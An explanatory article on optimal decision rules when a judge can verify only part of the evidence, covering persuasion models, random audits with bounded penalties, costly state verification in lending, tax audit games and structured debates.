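# Optimal decision rules for judges who can check only part of the evidence

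## The judge's problem: many facts and few checks

Persuasion with partial verification is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the outcome also depends on others' choices. A decision maker must rule on a request. The people who know the facts want a particular ruling, and he can confirm only part of what they tell him. Employers, courts, insurers and shoppers regularly face this problem. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out which decision rule leads to the fewest errors in one version of the problem after another. Such a rule covers which fact to confirm, whether to pick it at random, and how to interpret evidence that an interested party has selected.

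*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) opens with cases of this kind. In one, a worker tells an employer how he did in two similar jobs. The employer wants to hire him only if his average performance was above some minimum, but has time to interview only one of his two former employers thoroughly. In another, the police have arrested a suspect on the word of two witnesses, and his lawyer asks for his release, claiming that their testimonies are seriously inconsistent. The judge wants to release him only if the testimonies really do contradict each other, but can investigate only one witness.

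A single check is less informative in the second case, though the two cases look alike. A glowing reference is favorable evidence about the worker's average even if the worker has said nothing. But the judge can't tell from one testimony alone whether it conflicts with the other. Checking one testimony helps only after the lawyer has described both, because the judge can then test half of the lawyer's account.

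### The terms

The *judge* is the uninformed party who makes the decision, whether in court or elsewhere, so the employer is also a judge. Many papers use listener, receiver or principal instead. The *speaker* (also sender or agent) knows the facts and wants the same ruling whatever they are. The worker, for example, wants the job even if he did poorly in both previous jobs. The speaker's *type* is everything he knows that bears on the decision, for instance "good in the first job, poor in the second". An *aspect* is one component of the type that the judge can check separately, such as the record in the first job. The judge does not know the speaker's type but knows how common each type is.

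A *check* is the judge's act of learning the true value of an aspect, for example by ringing the first employer. In the basic models, a check never gives a wrong answer. *Hard evidence* is a demonstration that is possible only if what it shows is true. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of the field by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), gives the example of someone who proves that she can play the piano by playing a classical sonata. She could not prove that she can't play by banging on the keys, since a pianist can do that too. A fact may therefore be provable when its opposite is not. *Cheap talk* is a statement that any type can make freely, such as "I did well in both jobs". In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes it from hard evidence by the menu of messages, which for cheap talk is the same whatever the facts are.

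A *mechanism* is the full set of rules for what the speaker may say, what the judge checks after each statement, and how he rules after each finding. For example, an employer might ask a candidate about both of her previous jobs, toss a coin to decide which former employer to call, and hire her if that employer confirms her account. The *persuasion rule* is the part of the mechanism that determines which statements or evidence lead the judge to rule in the speaker's favor. A judge has *commitment* if he can bind himself to a mechanism before anyone speaks, as a firm does when it publishes a hiring policy that it would be embarrassed to break.

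A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if every type of participant does best under it by telling the truth. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's introduction to the work behind the 2007 economics prize, credits the notion to Leonid Hurwicz in 1972. For example, if a lost-property office asks people to describe the contents of a wallet and fines those who get them wrong, a stranger has good reason to admit that the wallet is not his. But honesty is only a means to good decisions. In their 2004 model, Glazer and Rubinstein expect every speaker to argue that the facts are on his side, and they look for the rule that leads to the fewest errors.

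The goal is to minimise the *error probability*, the chance that the ruling differs from the one a fully informed judge would make. If 30 applicants in 100 deserve the job and the employer hires nobody, the error probability is 0.3. When a mechanism uses checks and coin tosses, each type has his own chance of error, which is the probability that the judge rejects him if his request is justified or accepts him if it is not. The error probability is the average of these chances, weighted by how common each type is.

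### Why talk alone fails

Suppose the judge can check nothing and must choose between yes and no. Write *q(m)* for the chance that he accepts after hearing message *m*. Every type wants acceptance and every type can send every message, so all of them send whichever message has the highest *q*. Call that highest value *q\**. The deserving and the undeserving now win with exactly the same probability. If a share *δ* of requests is justified, the error probability is

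*δ*(1 − *q\**) + (1 − *δ*)*q\**.

This is a straight line in *q\**, so it is lowest at one end, where the employer either rejects everybody and errs with probability *δ* or accepts everybody and errs with probability 1 − *δ*. With *δ* = 0.3, he does best to hire nobody, which gives an error probability of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for hiring everybody and 0.5 for tossing a coin. He could have reached 0.3 without listening. Commitment does not help him either, because the calculation already allows him any rule.

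*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies the version of the problem in which the judge cannot commit. The buyer in their model always buys if the price is below the product's average value and never buys if it is above, whatever the seller says. Ball and Gao point out that salespeople, job candidates and politicians talk a great deal in these circumstances, which the standard theory of cheap talk cannot explain.

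The argument depends on several assumptions, and talk can regain some influence when one of them fails. If speaker and judge want the same thing, as a patient and his doctor usually do, the speaker can tell the truth and the judge can believe him. Wolitzky works through a more surprising example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The value to the buyer of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller announces which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is the average value of the better good. The buyer can believe the announcement because the seller does not care which good he sells.

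The range of possible rulings also matters. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, studies a judge who can choose any action between 0 and 1, such as the size of a loan, and a speaker who always wants more. An applicant who cares only about the average amount is indifferent between half the loan for certain and a coin toss between all and nothing. A committed judge can attach those two outcomes to different reports, and the applicant then loses nothing by choosing the report that fits the facts. No such pair exists when the ruling is yes or no, because two lotteries that the speaker likes equally give him the same chance of a yes and so are the same lottery. The gain from a wider range is fragile, because an indifferent speaker also loses nothing by talking at random. Iakovlev shows that a fully committed judge can then guarantee himself no more than he would get with no communication.

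If several speakers all know the facts and some ruling is bad for all of them, the judge can keep them honest by threatening to impose that ruling whenever their reports differ. Wolitzky presents this as an illustration more than a realistic assumption. The threat does not work in a dispute with two possible rulings and two opposed parties, because any ruling that hurts one side pleases the other.

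A check makes a bigger difference. In Ball and Gao's model, a product has several attributes, each good or bad, and the buyer can inspect one. Suppose a product has three attributes and only one is good. A buyer who picks an attribute at random finds the good one a third of the time. If the seller names the two best attributes and the buyer inspects one of those at random, he finds the good one half the time, because it is always among the two. The buyer still buys only if the attribute he inspects is good, so the seller's words help only by steering the inspection. A seller with no good attributes gains nothing from them. The buyer will follow the seller's advice only if the price is within certain limits, because he is free to inspect the third attribute instead. Talk that steers a check can also help the judge. In one version of the employer's problem, Glazer and Rubinstein find that it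 cuts the probability of error from 1/4 to 1/6.

### Four choices that separate the models

Models of the problem differ mainly in who picks the evidence. In the 2004 model, the judge does, and he may choose at random so that the speaker cannot prepare for the choice. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the speaker decides what to show, and the judge has to allow for that selection. Their example is an election with ten voters. If a friend tells you that three particular voters support candidate A, you may take the three as typical, but if someone who wants you to believe that A will win tells you the same thing, you suspect that he looked for three supporters.

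A rival can also pick the evidence. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats a debate as a mechanism by which an uninformed listener draws information from two informed debaters with opposed positions. Ben-Porath and colleagues retell an example of Lipman and Seppi's that shows how much a rival can add. Two lawyers know the true amount of some damages. The first wants a high figure and the second a low one. The second holds documents, each of which proves only that the damages are not one particular wrong amount, and he may show just one. The first lawyer names a figure, and the judge accepts it unless the second lawyer refutes it, in which case the judge accepts the second lawyer's figure. If the first lawyer inflates the figure, the second can refute it with one document, but no document refutes the true amount. So the first lawyer names the true amount, and the judge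 learns it exactly, even though a single document rules out only one wrong amount.

Checks may be limited in number or cost money. An employer with time for one call has no reason to save it, so he only has to decide whom to call. Glazer and Rubinstein contrast this case with Robert Townsend's 1979 model of insurance, in which the insurer can verify the client's wealth at a cost and has to decide whether to do so. A judge who pays for checks cannot aim only to minimize errors, because at some point avoiding another error costs more than it is worth. Ball and Gao cite two models in which several *claimants* compete for a prize that the judge hands out, one with a price per check and the other with a cap on the number of claimants he may check.

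Whether people lie to the judge depends partly on what happens to those he catches. In the 2004 model, a speaker with an unjustified request who is caught lying only loses the case, which he would also have lost by telling the truth, so he risks nothing by lying. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which a fine deters lying. A judge wants to give one dollar to a person who holds two documents and nothing to people who hold only one of them. He asks anyone who claims to hold both to produce one, chosen by a coin toss. A person with a single document gets away with the claim half the time, so without a fine the lie is worth 50 cents on average. With a fine of ten dollars for failing to produce the document, the lie is worth minus $4.50, so nobody tells it. They add that fines that large are unnatural in many settings, and much of the later work assumes a *bounded penalty*, one that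 cannot exceed a fixed limit. The limit matters because a lower chance of an audit requires a heavier threat to keep reports truthful, as *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) notes.

Finally, the judge may or may not be able to commit to a rule. The problem with being unable to commit is clearest when checks cost money. Suppose a rule makes everybody honest because the judge promises to verify certain claims. When such a claim arrives, he already expects it to be true and would rather save the money. Ben-Porath and colleagues observe that if speakers foresee this, they lose their reason to be honest. A *credible rule* avoids this problem because the judge would still want to follow it after hearing the speaker, given how speakers behave under it. Iakovlev considers intermediate cases, in which the judge chooses the probability that his own rule will bind him.

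| Choice | Possible answers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evidence | The judge, the speaker or a rival | A recruiter decides which referee to ring; an applicant decides which letter to attach |
| What limits the checks | A cap on their number, or a price for each | A customs officer has time to open one suitcase; an insurer pays a surveyor for every visit |
| What a caught liar loses | Only the case, or something more | A job applicant goes home without the job; a taxpayer owes a fine on top of the tax |
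| Whether the judge can commit | Yes, no or in part | A university publishes its admission rule; a shopper makes up his mind at the counter |

### What "optimal" means

Glazer and Rubinstein call a mechanism optimal if it has the lowest error probability when every speaker does whatever makes acceptance most likely. They give no weight to the speaker's own welfare. In one of their examples, each of two aspects has a value from 1 to 5, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the request is justified if the values add up to 6, 8 or 10, which happens in nine combinations. The judge could accept anyone who can show an aspect with the value 5. Or he could ask for both values, toss a coin to decide which one to check, and accept if the claim holds. Either way he errs in 8 cases out of 25 on average, and no mechanism does better, so both are optimal. Yet the speaker wins with probability 9/25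 under the first rule and 17/25 under the second. Under the first rule, four justified types lose and four unjustified ones win, while under the second, the justified always win and each of the sixteen unjustified types wins half the time. A judge who thinks it twice as bad to grant a bad request as to refuse a good one would therefore prefer the first rule, since his weighted errors over the 25 combinations add up to 12 under the first and 16 under the second. Glazer and Rubinstein note that their results survive if the judge weights his errors this way, though the optimal rule may well change.

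## Random audits and bounded penalties, from 1968

The ten-dollar fine in Ben-Porath and colleagues' two-document example was far more than the judge needed. Since his check caught half of the liars, any fine above the one-dollar prize would have kept people honest. Alternatively, he could have kept the ten-dollar fine and left four claims in five unchecked. Economists worked out this trade-off between heavy penalties and frequent checks mainly for crime, loans and taxes, where the judge is a court, a lender or a tax office, and a check is usually called an audit.

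### How often to check

Let *g* be what a lie gains the speaker if the judge misses it, and *F* what it costs him if the judge catches it, both compared with telling the truth. If the judge catches lies with probability *p*, a lie is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*.

It does not pay as long as

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

To deter lying, the judge has to catch at least half of all lies when the penalty equals the gain, one in ten when it is nine times the gain, and one in a hundred when it is 99 times the gain. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, *F* is zero for a liar, so only certain detection will deter him. The judge can check only one of two facts, so he cannot guarantee detection and has to accept some lies.

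*p* is the chance of catching the lie, which may be lower than the chance of an audit. If an audit catches only half of the false claims it checks, the judge has to audit twice as often to reach the same *p*.

### Rare checks and heavy penalties

The condition seems to recommend enormous penalties, since audits cost money and threats do not. The classic statement of this argument is by Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how hard it should punish them. He wrote the total loss from crime as

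*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*.

Here *O* is the number of offenses, and *D* is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. *C* is the cost of police and courts, which rises with the chance of conviction *p*. The last term is the social cost of the punishments, where *f* is the punishment per conviction, measured by its cost to the offender. The factor *b* is about zero for fines, because somebody else receives the money, and more than one for prison, which hurts the prisoner and costs the public money.

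Suppose offenders care only about the average punishment, *pf*, where *p* is the chance of conviction and *f* is the punishment. If the state halves *p* and doubles *f*, the average stays the same, and so do the number of offenses, the harm and the cost of punishment. But the state spends less on police and courts. It can repeat the step, so the loss is smallest when *p* is close to zero and *f* is enormous. The possible savings were large. Becker reports that public spending on seven major felonies in the United States in 1965 averaged about $500 per reported offense and $2,000 per arrest.

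Becker did not think real offenders fitted this case. Estimates for the American states suggested that crime responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. In his model, this means offenders like risk. A small chance of a terrible punishment then deters them less than a larger chance of a moderate one, and the best policy keeps both the chance and the severity of punishment moderate. He also rejected Jeremy Bentham's rule that punishment should be more severe when it is less certain. The rule is right if the state can adjust only certainty or only severity, but when it can adjust both, more harmful offenses often call for a higher chance of conviction and a heavier sentence.

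Even when offenders dislike risk, several things prevent the extreme policy. The simplest is that a fine can't take more than a person has. Someone who can gain $1,000 by lying and has $4,000 to lose will lie unless the chance of detection is at least one in five, however large the fine set by law. The law limits other punishments too. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, mention that the American constitution forbids the government to torture tax evaders. Penalties are even more limited when the judge can only withhold or take back a prize.

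Mistakes are another obstacle. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns one honest person in ten. Honest people now risk the penalty too, so the judge needs a slightly higher chance of an audit to deter lying, *g*/(*g* + 0.9*F*). With a penalty of nine times the gain, he audits 11 percent of claims, and an honest person loses a tenth of *g* on average. If he raises the penalty to 999 times the gain, he can audit only one claim in 900, and the average loss of the honest hardly changes. But about one honest person in 9,000 now loses 999 times what a lie would have been worth to him. People who dislike risk would hate such a rule, even if they never lied.

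Risk aversion is therefore an objection only in some circumstances. If the judge makes no mistakes, so that only offenders risk punishment, their risk aversion strengthens the case for rare and heavy punishment, because they fear the gamble more than a certain penalty of the same average severity. Becker acknowledged that society might dislike the growing gap between the few offenders it punishes and the many it doesn't. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too harsh. English law in the eighteenth century threatened death for many lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom carried out the sentence.

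A uniform maximum penalty also gives an offender no reason to stop at a small offense, a point that George Stigler developed in 1970. A policyholder who has decided to exaggerate a loss by $1,000, and already faces the heaviest fine the law allows, may as well exaggerate it by $5,000. If the insurer catches one lie in ten, he has a 90% chance of keeping the extra $4,000, so the fine for the bigger lie has to be at least $36,000 higher to hold him to the smaller one. This matters only if some people will lie whatever the judge does, which is true of most populations.

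### Why lenders ask for a fixed sum

A lender faces the same problem as a tax office. The borrower knows how his business did, but the lender must pay accountants to find out. Economists call this problem *costly state verification*, after Townsend's 1979 paper *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. Townsend wanted to explain why private firms issue bonds that pay a fixed amount however well the firm does, and why insurance policies leave small losses uninsured. In theory, people who want to share risks should let payments vary with everything that happens.

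Townsend reasoned that a borrower whose income goes unchecked would report whatever led to the smallest payment. If the contract let him pay $10,000 after reporting one income and $15,000 after reporting another, with no audit in either case, he would always report the first. The payment must therefore be the same for all incomes that the lender does not audit. An audit has to lead to a smaller payment, because in Townsend's model the borrower himself calls for the audit, as a firm does when it declares bankruptcy, and he would not do so if he then had to pay more than the fixed sum. Townsend showed that under fairly general conditions the audits should cover all incomes below some level and none above it, where the borrower pays the fixed sum.

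The same contract describes insurance with a deductible. The policyholder pays a premium, covers small losses himself, and files a claim only for a large loss, which the insurer verifies. How often the parties verify depends on the cost of verification. In an example where that cost is a fixed fraction of the insurance payment, Townsend found that they verify every loss if verification is free, and that insurance disappears as the cost approaches the whole payment.

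Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, showed that in a simple model of lending the best contract is the standard debt contract, in which the borrower either repays a fixed amount or defaults, and on default the lender audits him and takes everything. Taking everything on default keeps audits rare. Suppose a project brings in $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000 with equal probability, an audit costs the lender $4,000, and the lender needs $34,000 on average after paying for audits. He can get this by setting the fixed repayment at $40,000. The borrower then defaults only when the project brings in $20,000, and the lender takes all of it.

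Now suppose the lender lets a borrower who makes $20,000 keep half of it. To recover the difference from the other three cases, he would have to raise the repayment to more than $43,000. A borrower who makes $40,000 can't pay that, so he defaults too, and the lender audits half the time instead of a quarter. Even if the lender takes the whole $40,000 in that case, he needs $47,000 in each of the other two. The borrower is left with $14,000 on average, compared with $15,000 under the harsher contract, and the $1,000 difference pays for the extra audits.

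Audits also make lending less attractive. Gale and Hellwig found that investment never exceeds the level it would reach if the lender could see everything, and falls below that level whenever there is some chance of a costly bankruptcy.

### Audits by lottery

These results assume that the lender either audits a report for certain or doesn't audit it at all. Townsend pointed out that random audits can reduce the cost. Suppose a project brings in either $20,000 or $60,000, and the contract takes all of the lower income and $40,000 of the higher one. A successful borrower who reports $20,000 saves $20,000 if the lender doesn't check. If the lender checks and takes everything, the borrower loses the $20,000 he would have kept by reporting honestly. His gain and his penalty are equal, so by the deterrence condition the lender can prevent lying by auditing a random half of the $20,000 reports,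 which halves the cost of auditing. Townsend called this a major criticism of his deterministic scheme, and noted that real bank audits, audits within companies and, reportedly, American tax audits are partly random.

Border and Sobel worked out what the best random audits look like. They borrowed their setting from Kurosawa's film about brigands who threaten to plunder a village, but they also had tax collectors and managers in mind. The brigands demand tribute without knowing how much each peasant owns, and searching a peasant's house costs them something. For each level of wealth a peasant might declare, they can announce in advance the tribute due, the chance of a search, and what they will take after one. They can never take more than the peasant owns or pay him more than they take.

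In one of their examples, here multiplied by ten to avoid fractions, half of the peasants own 10 coins, a quarter own 20 and a quarter own 30. A search costs 10 coins. The brigands could demand 10 coins from everyone and never search. They could demand 20 and search everyone who claims to have only 10. Or they could demand 30 and search everyone who claims to have less. All three plans bring in 10 coins per peasant after the cost of searches. The best plan with random searches brings in 11:

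| Declared wealth | Chance of a search | Payment without a search | Payment after a search, if the declaration was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coins | 3/5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 coins | 1/5 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 coins | none | 22 | no search takes place |

No peasant gains by lying to the brigands, because they take everything from anyone they catch. A peasant who owns 20 coins and admits it keeps nothing four times out of five and all 20 otherwise, an average of 4 coins. If he declares 10, he keeps 10 coins two times out of five, which also averages 4. A peasant with 30 coins keeps 8 on average if he is honest. Declaring 20 would leave him 10 coins four times out of five, and declaring 10 would leave him 20 coins two times out of five, so either lie also averages 8.

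The chance of a search falls as declared wealth rises, and Border and Sobel proved that this is a general feature of efficient schemes when people care only about average amounts. Richer people pay more, so anyone who lies will understate his wealth. The low declarations are therefore the ones that may be false, and the brigands never need to search those who declare the most. A tax office that followed this rule would compare people within, for example, an occupation or a district, and look into the surgeon who reports little for a surgeon, rather than simply pursue the poor. When people want to overstate something, such as insurance losses, the high reports are the suspicious ones.

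The last column of the table is odd because an honest peasant with 20 coins pays nothing if the brigands search him, so he hopes for a search. If the brigands instead took 16 coins from him whether or not they searched, they would earn the same from him on average. But a peasant with 30 coins who declared 20 would then hand over only 16 when not searched, and the lie would leave him 11.2 coins on average instead of 8. To keep him honest, the brigands would have to cut their demand on the richest peasants from 22 coins to 18.8, and their net income would fall from 11 to 10.2 coins per peasant. The high payment up front deters lying, and only honest peasants can get the refund that makes up for it.

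Larger rewards would save even more on searches. If the brigands could pay peasants, they might search only one in a hundred of those who declare 20 coins and give 475 coins to each one they find honest. They would then net 11.24 coins per peasant, and they could get as close to 11.25 as they liked by making the rewards rarer and larger. This is Becker's argument with a reward in place of the punishment, and it fails for a similar reason. Border and Sobel ruled out such schemes because at some point nobody would believe the promise.

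Some of these results still hold if people dislike risk. Border and Sobel cite work by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png on that case, in which honest people still do at least as well with an audit as without one. But it no longer makes sense to take everything from a person or to refund everything, because swings that large hurt him more than they save the auditor. The auditor still checks low-tax reports more often, but Border and Sobel could not say whether taxes always rise with income in this case.

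Random audits also help when audits are limited in number rather than costly. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a judge who divides something among several people but can audit only some of them. Each person wants as much as possible. The best rule combines random audits of selected people with changes in what they receive, because the threat of an audit alone is not enough to keep everyone honest.

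### An auditor who cannot commit

All these schemes require the auditor to commit to checking, because an auditor who expects honest reports would rather save the cost. Border and Sobel add that he may also owe the honest person a refund. If the peasants expect the brigands to take everything after any search, the brigands can do no better than a non-random plan, and their take in the example falls back to 10 coins. Border and Sobel suggest, not entirely seriously, that brigands might swear oaths by a vindictive god or set up a bureaucracy to carry out the searches as announced.

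If the tax office doesn't commit to an audit policy in advance, the office and the taxpayers play a game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. In an example with 1,800 taxpayers, half had a good year and owe $1,000, and the other half had a bad year and owe nothing. Anyone can report a bad year. An audit costs the office $200, and anyone caught lying pays the tax plus a $1,000 fine. Taxpayers won't all stay honest, because the office would stop auditing and everyone would then report a bad year. That couldn't last either, because half of the reports would be false and the office would want to audit them all.

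In equilibrium both sides randomize. The office audits half of the bad-year reports, because when the fine equals the tax, that rate makes taxpayers with a good year indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The office is indifferent about auditing when the average amount recovered per audit equals the $200 cost. It collects $2,000 from each liar it catches, so one bad-year report in ten must be false. That happens when 100 of the 900 people with a good year lie, which brings the total to 1,000 bad-year reports. The office audits 500 of them, spends $100,000 and collects $100,000 from the 50 liars it finds. Its net revenue is the $800,000 paid by the 800 honest people with a good year.

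If the office could bind itself to audit half of the bad-year reports, nobody would gain by lying. It would collect $900,000 and spend $90,000 on 450 audits that find nothing. That leaves $810,000, which is $10,000 more than it would keep without the commitment, even though each audit looks like a waste of money.

Penalties also work differently in this game. Suppose the fines go to the treasury and the office counts only the tax it recovers. The office is then willing to audit only if at least one in five bad-year reports is false, so a quarter of the people with a good year lie. Raising the fine from $1,000 to $9,000 doesn't change that share. It only lets the office audit a tenth of the bad-year reports instead of half. How often people lie depends on the cost of an audit relative to the tax it recovers, so the fine affects only how often the office audits.

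One remedy is to give the decision to somebody with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) uses a model of income tax audits to show that a government that leaves audit policy to a manager can do as well as one that can commit fully. The manager's pay needs to depend only on totals that the public can observe. A government that keeps the decision and commits only to the same totals does worse.

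Field data can indicate how much commitment is worth. Di Porto and co-authors fitted an audit game of this kind to Italian audit records. Because inspectors choose whom to visit, the share of cheats they find is a poor guide to the share in the population, but the game's equilibrium conditions make it possible to estimate evasion from such records. The researchers then simulated a policy with commitment and computed the loss from leaving audit decisions to decentralized enforcement. Their estimate assumes that inspectors and taxpayers behave as the game predicts, an assumption that an experiment does not need.

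### Audits in the field

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit.

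The audits found very little evasion on income that third parties had already reported to the authority, such as wages declared by an employer. People concealed about 40 percent of the income that only they reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of this self-reported income, but neither affected how much they reported of the rest. This fits the deterrence condition if *p* is the chance of detection. A Danish employee who hides his wages contradicts a figure the authority already holds, so he can expect to be caught even if audits are rare. A plumber who takes cash may be caught only if he is audited. The low overall rate of evasion in Denmark is therefore weak evidence that rare audits are enough by themselves.

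Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits reduce theft by officials in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The normal chance of a government audit was about 4 percent, but officials in randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials had actually cost, and Olken compared the total cost with the village's accounts. The threat of a certain audit reduced the missing share of spending by 8 percentage points, from about 28 percent. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

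About a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. In the simplest model this should not happen, because any penalty is enough to deter theft when *p* equals one. But an auditor who arrives after the road is finished may find irregular paperwork without being able to prove theft, and officials who expect this face a much smaller *p* than the announced one. Olken also found that project officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their own relatives, a favor that is harder to detect in the accounts.

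## A debate with one argument on each side, 2001

An auditor has to search for what people hide, but in a dispute each side has a reason to bring out what the other would rather omit. A judge can benefit from this even if he has no time to check anything himself. In their 2001 paper on debates, Glazer and Rubinstein worked out how he should decide when he can take in only two pieces of evidence. Their model has no lying or fines. The debaters only choose which true facts to show, and the judge has to infer what their choices mean.

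### Five facts and two arguments

Suppose Anna and Ben are debating which of two television channels is better, with a friend as judge. Anna argues for channel A and Ben for channel B. An expert all three respect has written five reports, one for each weekday, and each report names the better channel for that day. Anna and Ben have read all five reports, but the friend has read none. He wants to side with the channel that was better on at least three days.

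The reports are the aspects, numbered 1 to 5. Each is equally likely to favor Anna or Ben, whatever the others show, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states. In the state AABBB, for example, aspects 1 and 2 favor Anna and the other three favor Ben, so Ben should win.

Debaters can show only aspects that favor their own side, and a debater with nothing to show loses. The judge has time for two arguments in total. If he had time for three, he could always decide correctly by asking Anna for three arguments in her favor and siding with her only if she produced them.

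A judge learns little from two arguments if he takes them at face value. In 30 of the 32 states both debaters have an argument to present, so a judge who heard one from each and counted them would nearly always have a tie. If he picked two reports and read them himself, he would go wrong in 10 of the 32 states on average. To do better, he has to infer something from what the debaters leave out.

### One speaker

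The simplest procedure lets only Anna speak and asks her for two aspects. If any two will do, she wins whenever she has at least two, which is wrong in the ten states where she has exactly two. The judge errs in only five states if he insists on two consecutive days. Anna then wrongly wins in the four states where she has exactly two days and they are consecutive, and she wrongly loses in ABABA, where she has a majority but no two days in a row.

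The best rule puts aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and aspects 4 and 5 in another. Anna wins if she can show two aspects from the same group. If she has three aspects, at least two must be in the same group, so she never loses a case she should win. She wrongly wins in four states (AABBB, ABABB, BAABB and BBBAA), so the error probability is 4/32, or 12.5 percent.

In *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, a chapter of his book *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein illustrates this rule with five experts, three men and two women. A speaker has to cite two experts of the same sex. If he cites a man and a woman, he must have been unable to find two supporters of the same sex, so he can't have three supporters. The requirement looks arbitrary because two men who support him are in themselves no better as evidence than a man and a woman.

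No other choice of winning pairs does better. Each winning pair causes one error, in the state where Anna has only those two aspects, so four or more pairs cause at least four errors. With fewer than four, Anna loses in some states where she should win. There are ten states in which she has exactly three aspects, and each winning pair lets her win in three of them. If there are three pairs, two of them must share an aspect, so both let her win in the same state. The three pairs therefore cover at most eight of the ten states. That leaves at least two errors in addition to the three the pairs cause, for a total of at least five. Two pairs cover at most six states, which gives at least six errors, and one pair or none gives even more.

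### Both at once

If Anna and Ben each show one aspect at the same moment, the judge can't make fewer than five errors. One rule that achieves this arranges the aspects in a circle, with 5 next to 1, and lets Ben win if his aspect is next to Anna's. In AABBB, Anna can show 1 or 2. Ben beats 1 with 5 and 2 with 3, but he has to guess which one she will show, so each of them wins half the time. This happens in ten close states, five that Anna deserves to win and five that Ben does. Each counts as half an error, for a total of five, and the judge decides the other 22 states correctly.

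If Ben could hear Anna first, he would not need to guess. Under the circle rule, he would then win all ten of those states, including the five that Anna deserves to win. Letting him hear her first therefore helps the judge only if the judge also changes the list of winning replies.

### An argument and a reply

Glazer and Rubinstein found a list that reduces the errors to three. Anna shows one aspect, Ben answers with one of his own, and the judge follows the first two columns of this table:

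| Anna shows | Ben wins only if he replies with | So Anna wins if she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

The third column follows from the second. Ben can reply with an aspect only if it favors him, so Anna wins if all the aspects he would need favor her. Each opening argument therefore amounts to a larger claim. When Anna shows aspect 2, she in effect claims that aspects 2, 3 and 5 all favor her, and Ben can refute her by showing that either 3 or 5 favors him.

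In the state BAABA, Anna has aspects 2, 3 and 5 and ought to win. If she opened with 3, Ben would answer with 4 and win. If she opened with 5, he could win with either 1 or 4. So she opens with 2. To win, Ben now needs 3 or 5, but he has neither. Whether he shows 1 or 4, the judge rightly sides with Anna.

If aspect 5 favored Ben instead, the state would be BAABB and Ben should win. If Anna opened with 2, he would reply with 5, and if she opened with 3, he would reply with 4, so she would lose either way.

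The rule gives the wrong result in three states. In AABBB, Anna opens with 1 and wins because Ben needs 2, which favors her. In BBAAB, she opens with 3 and wins because Ben needs 4, which also favors her. She should lose in both states, since only two of the five aspects favor her. In ABABA, Anna has a majority but loses, because Ben can counter 1 with 2 and either 3 or 5 with 4. The error probability is 3/32, or a little over 9 percent.

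In *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, Blanchenay (2010) writes that taking turns helps because the debater who is in the right can more easily corner the other. Glazer and Rubinstein report that letting the judge choose the second speaker after hearing the first argument does not lower the minimum number of mistakes from three.

### Why three is the minimum

Any rule of this kind amounts to a list of five claims, one for each aspect that Anna might show first, and she wins if at least one of the claims is true. If a claim covers only one aspect, Ben has no winning reply to it, and Anna wins whenever she has that aspect. That outcome is wrong when she has no other aspect or only one other, which makes five errors. So in a good rule every claim covers at least two aspects.

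A two-aspect claim causes one error, in the state where Anna has only those two aspects, while a three-aspect claim causes none, since three is a majority. There are ten states where Anna has exactly three aspects. She wins in three of them with a two-aspect claim, but in only one with a three-aspect claim. Five three-aspect claims would therefore cover five of the ten states and leave five errors. One two-aspect claim and four three-aspect claims cover at most seven states, which leaves at least three errors and brings the total to at least four with the error from the two-aspect claim. With two two-aspect claims, the list covers at most nine states, so the uncovered state and the two errors from those claims make at least three. Three or more two-aspect claims cause at least three errors by themselves.

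The table above has two claims about two aspects. Another list reaches the same minimum with three:

- against 1, Ben needs 2;
- against 2, he needs 3;
- against 3, he needs 1 or 4;
- against 4, he needs 5;
- against 5, he needs 1 or 3.

All three errors now favor Anna, in AABBB, BAABB and BBBAA, and she never loses a case she deserves to win.

### Why the order of speaking matters

If all aspects carry equal weight, it seems natural that either all replies should be equally good or some aspects should be stronger than others. Glazer and Rubinstein express the idea of a fixed ranking in their *debate consistency principle*, which rules out both x winning when y is the reply and y winning when x is the reply.

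The optimal table breaks this principle. Anna wins if she opens with 1 and Ben replies with 3, and she also wins if she opens with 3 and he replies with 1. The aspect raised first wins in both cases, so neither is stronger than the other.

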